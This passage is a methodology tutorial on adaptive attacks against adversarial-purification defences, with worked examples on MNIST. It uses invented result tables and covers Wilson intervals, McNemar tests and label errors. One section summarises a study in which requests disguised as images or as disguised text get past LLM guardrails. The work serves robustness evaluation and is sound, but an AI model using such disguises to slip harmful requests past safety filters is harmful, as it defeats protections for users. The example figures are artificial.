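2. Choose a loss that increases as the attack gets closer to causing an error.
3. Run the simplest attack that includes the whole defence.
4. Examine the images on which it fails, form a hypothesis about why, change the attack accordingly and run it again.

The table shows how the attack improves.

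| Attack at ε = 0.2 | Still correct with the purifier |
|---|---|
| PGD against the classifier alone | 962 |
| PGD with BPDA for the whole purifier | 611 |
| PGD through the autoencoder, with BPDA only for the rounding | 418 |
| The same, aimed at each of the nine wrong digits in turn | 362 |
| The same, from ten random starting points | 347 |
| The same, with twice as many steps | 346 |

Applying BPDA to the whole purifier leaves out the autoencoder's effect on the image. The autoencoder has usable gradients, so the attack should use them and approximate only the rounding. Doubling the number of steps at the end causes just one more misclassification, which suggests that this attack has converged, though a different attack might still do better.

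The second step, choosing the loss, is easy to get wrong. One of the thirteen defences had a detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising all the scores equally also does this and leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 55% to 37%.

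A suitable loss can still have an unsuitable gradient. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

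Programming errors can also weaken an attack. In the code for a third defence, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with a loss based on the logits. These success rates normally differ by only a few percentage points. The code omitted the sign function from the PGD formula, so the steps became tiny whenever the classifier was confident. Using an established attack library avoids such mistakes.

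*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a direct test of whether an attack is strong enough. The evaluator builds a close copy of the defence with a known adversarial example planted inside the budget, then runs the original attack on the copy. If the attack cannot find the planted example, its failure on the real defence is little evidence of robustness. Finding the planted example does not prove that the attack would find every other one.

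### Raising the budget

The designers then run the adaptive PGD attack at several budgets.

| ε | No purifier | Purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 995 | 989 |
| 0.05 | 926 | 957 |
| 0.10 | 718 | 836 |
| 0.15 | 259 | 602 |
| 0.20 | 21 | 347 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 52 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy has to reach zero at some budget, so if it levelled off at 20%, say, the attack would be faulty. Reporting the whole curve also makes it harder to choose a budget that flatters the defence. For example, the purifier's advantage is 31 images at ε = 0.05 and 343 at ε = 0.15.

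Carlini and colleagues suggest using a binary search to find the smallest budget that causes a misclassification for each image. In the example, the median of these budgets is about 0.12 without the purifier and 0.17 with it.

### Transfer and gradient-free attacks

Gradient masking could still be weakening PGD, so the designers add attacks that do not use the purifier's gradients. For a transfer attack, they train a substitute purifier and classifier, attack those, and run the resulting images through the real system, which still classifies 815 correctly. Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores, leaves 402 correct, and an attack that uses only the predicted label leaves 431. All three are weaker than PGD, which leaves 347 correct, as expected if the gradients are useful.

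Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Their success depends heavily on the choice of substitute model. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, an attack using images made against one diffusion purifier transferred to others of the same type and did better than several attacks designed for diffusion purifiers.

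As a last check, the designers try a few hundred thousand random changes to each of 100 images. None of these changes causes an error that the other attacks missed.

They then count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly both unmodified and after every attack. This leaves 318 images, 29 fewer than after PGD alone. The designers should look at those 29. If the images have something in common, such as very thin strokes, the gradient attack may have a fixable fault.

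### What simpler defences achieve

The designers compare the purifier with three simpler options: no purifier, a slight blur, and a threshold that turns every pixel black or white. A complicated purifier is hard to justify if one of these works as well.

Each alternative defence also needs its own adaptive attack. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, accuracy with JPEG compression on 60 images of shop pages was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With a little random noise instead, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. Testing only the new purifier with an adaptive attack would make these transformations look better than they are. Testing every defence with pre-generated attacks could hide the differences between them.

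In the invented results, 704 blurred images are classified correctly after the pre-generated attack, but only 22 after all the attacks. With the threshold, 784 images are still correct after all the attacks, compared with 318 with the purifier, because few MNIST pixels are close enough to 0.5 for the attacker to push them across it. Square Attack leaves 803 images correct against the threshold, while adaptive PGD leaves 861. The gradient attack is evidently not working well against the threshold, so the 784 may overstate robustness much more than the 318 does. An attack designed for thresholds would concentrate on pixels between 0.3 and 0.7, the only ones it could push across 0.5.

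### How much of the benefit comes from the purifier

The accuracy of a defended system depends on all its parts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, examined this for guardrails, filters placed in front of an AI model to block harmful requests. The model also refuses some requests by itself, and published results usually count the two kinds of refusal together.

Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by the model and by the guardrail separately, using 100 requests for each combination of model and disguise. When the request was in an image, a guardrail that could process only text blocked nothing, so all the refusals came from the model. When the request was disguised text, the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share was 99% when the evaluators gave it the undisguised request, which a guardrail in use would never receive.

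Only 14 images survive all the attacks without the imagined purifier, so at least 304 of the 318 that survive with it depend on it. This comparison shows the purifier's effect because the designers did not retrain the classifier. In ME-Net, where the purifier deletes random pixels, the classifier was instead trained on purified images. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the full defence to 15% accuracy, but they could not get the classifier alone below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to have come from the training, so the designers of such a defence need to test the retrained classifier without the purifier.

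The guardrail study also shows why a defence should not be tested with information it would not have in use. One defence in the study reduced successful attacks by 63 points when it was given the undisguised request, but by a statistically insignificant 3 points when it was given what the attacker had sent. Adjusting a purifier's strength separately for each attack creates a similar problem, because in use the attack is not known in advance.

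### Intervals for one accuracy

The undefended classifier's 995 correct labels out of 1,000 would vary with a different random sample of images. The Wilson interval gives a range for the accuracy on the whole population of similar images. For an observed accuracy p on n images, it is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.995 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 98.8% to 99.8%.

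The more familiar formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 99.1% to 99.9%. It estimates the sampling error from the observed accuracy, which is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 1,000 correct out of 1,000, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the true accuracy is certain to be 100%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for this reason. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the Wilson formula finds the true accuracies that are compatible with the observed one. For 1,000 out of 1,000, it gives 99.6% to 100%, close to the rule of three. In simulations with yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson intervals and a Bayesian alternative performed best.

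The formula assumes that the images are independent, but MNIST's 10,000 test digits come from at most 298 people, and one person's digits resemble each other. The interval is therefore somewhat too narrow for digits from new writers.

### Comparing two defences on the same images

After the pre-generated attack, the classifier labels 976 images correctly with the threshold and 962 with the purifier. The Wilson intervals, 96.5% to 98.4% and 94.8% to 97.2%, overlap, but both defences were tested on the same images, so a paired test can compare them image by image.

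| | Threshold correct | Threshold wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier correct | 952 | 10 |
| Purifier wrong | 24 | 14 |

McNemar's test uses only the 34 images on which the defences disagree. If the two were equally accurate, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either defence, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would have a probability of 2.4%. This is evidence that the threshold does better under this attack. If the designers made ten such comparisons, they would need a probability below 0.5% in each to keep the overall risk of a false finding at 5%.

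Yadav and Bottou use an approximate version of this test and say that four extra errors in 10,000 images are enough to call one classifier worse. That threshold is too lenient for such small numbers. Even if all four disagreements favour the same classifier, the exact one-sided probability is 1/16, or 6.3%.

### Retraining the models

Training starts from random parameters, so the same method can produce purifiers that differ in robustness. The designers therefore train both networks five times. They repeat the full set of attacks on each pair, because reusing the images made against the first pair would only be a transfer attack on the others.

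The five systems keep the correct label on 318, 287, 352, 301 and 334 of the same 1,000 test images. The mean is 318.4, and the standard deviation is 26 images, or 2.6 percentage points. A rival method that scores two points higher in a single training run could therefore be ahead by chance.

### Why statistics cannot correct for a weak attack

These calculations measure the uncertainty from the choice of images and from training, but they don't account for adversarial examples that an attack failed to find. After the pre-generated attack, the purifier's Wilson interval is 94.8% to 97.2%. The later attacks reduce accuracy on the same images to 31.8%, 63 points below the bottom of that interval. Testing a million images with the pre-generated attack would have made the interval much narrower without making it a better estimate of robust accuracy.

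The upper end of an interval for accuracy after an attack is also an upper limit for robust accuracy, but the lower end is not a lower limit for it, because a better attack could reduce accuracy further. Similarly, McNemar's test and the five training runs can show that one defence does better under these attacks, but a stronger attack could reverse the order.

### Choosing the test sets

A test on MNIST should include all ten digits, since zeros and ones are too easy to tell apart. For a harder task in the same format, EMNIST Balanced is a better choice than Letters, because Letters exists in versions with 26 and 37 classes. The networks must be retrained for the new classes. EMNIST Digits is less suitable as an independent test of a purifier trained on MNIST, because both datasets come from the same NIST collection and some test digits may also be in the training data.

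QMNIST also contains reconstructions of the 50,000 lost test images. After realignment, no pixel in the reconstructed training images differs from the official version by more than 3 of 255 grey levels, far less than a budget of 0.2. Yadav and Bottou compared the error rates of several classifiers trained on MNIST:

| Classifier | Official 10,000 | Restored 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
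| Support-vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combined model | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Error rates are slightly higher on the restored images, but the ranking hardly changes. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places, but they differ by only four images on the official test set. The restored images would be most useful for the imagined purifier if its designers changed it after seeing the first test results. Using all 50,000 would also make the sampling error about seven times smaller than using 1,000.

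A claim about images in general also has to be tested on photographs, for example from CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Thresholding would ruin most photographs, so a purifier that does no better than thresholding on digits might still be useful on photographs.

### Wrong labels in MNIST

Some of the official MNIST test labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to select 100 suspicious test images and showed each to five reviewers. For 15 images, fewer than three reviewers agreed with the official label. A majority chose the algorithm's suggested label for ten of these, and the other five had no clear replacement. The reviewers did not check the other 9,900 test images, so there may be more errors. An earlier paper on the same method, *Confident Learning* (2019), also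 found wrong labels in the training set.

On the full test set, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten images, fewer than the 15 with doubtful labels. If one classifier scores 99.5% and another 99.6%, the second's entire lead could come from matching the ten official labels that people corrected, in which case the first made no more real mistakes than the second. A classifier that read every digit as people do would be marked wrong on at least those ten images and score at most 99.9%. The evaluator can repeat the comparison without the 15 images, and should not rank the classifiers if the order changes.

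Label errors have a negligible effect on the purifier's result under attack. A random sample of 1,000 images contains one or two of the 15 mislabelled images on average, while the purifier gets 671 fewer images right under the full set of attacks than on clean images. CIFAR-10 has more confirmed errors, 54 in 10,000, but Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing them did not change the ranking of the models they compared.

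### The completed results

The numbers in the table are invented. They are counts of correct labels out of 1,000 for one trained system of each kind, at an L∞ budget of 0.2.

| Test | No purifier | Blur | Threshold | Purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 995 | 986 | 984 | 989 |
| PGD against the classifier alone | 21 | 704 | 976 | 962 |
| Adaptive PGD | 21 | 34 | 861 | 347 |
| Transfer from a substitute | 388 | 655 | 972 | 815 |
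| Square Attack | 58 | 97 | 803 | 402 |
| Label-only attack | 73 | 118 | 829 | 431 |
| All attacks, combined per image | 14 | 22 | 784 | 318 |
| 95% interval for the combined result | 0.8–2.3% | 1.5–3.3% | 75.7–80.8% | 29.0–34.8% |

The recovered fraction is 0.97 after the pre-generated attack and 0.31 after all the attacks. The designers can claim that an attacker who knows this purifier can make the system mislabel about two thirds of MNIST digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.2.
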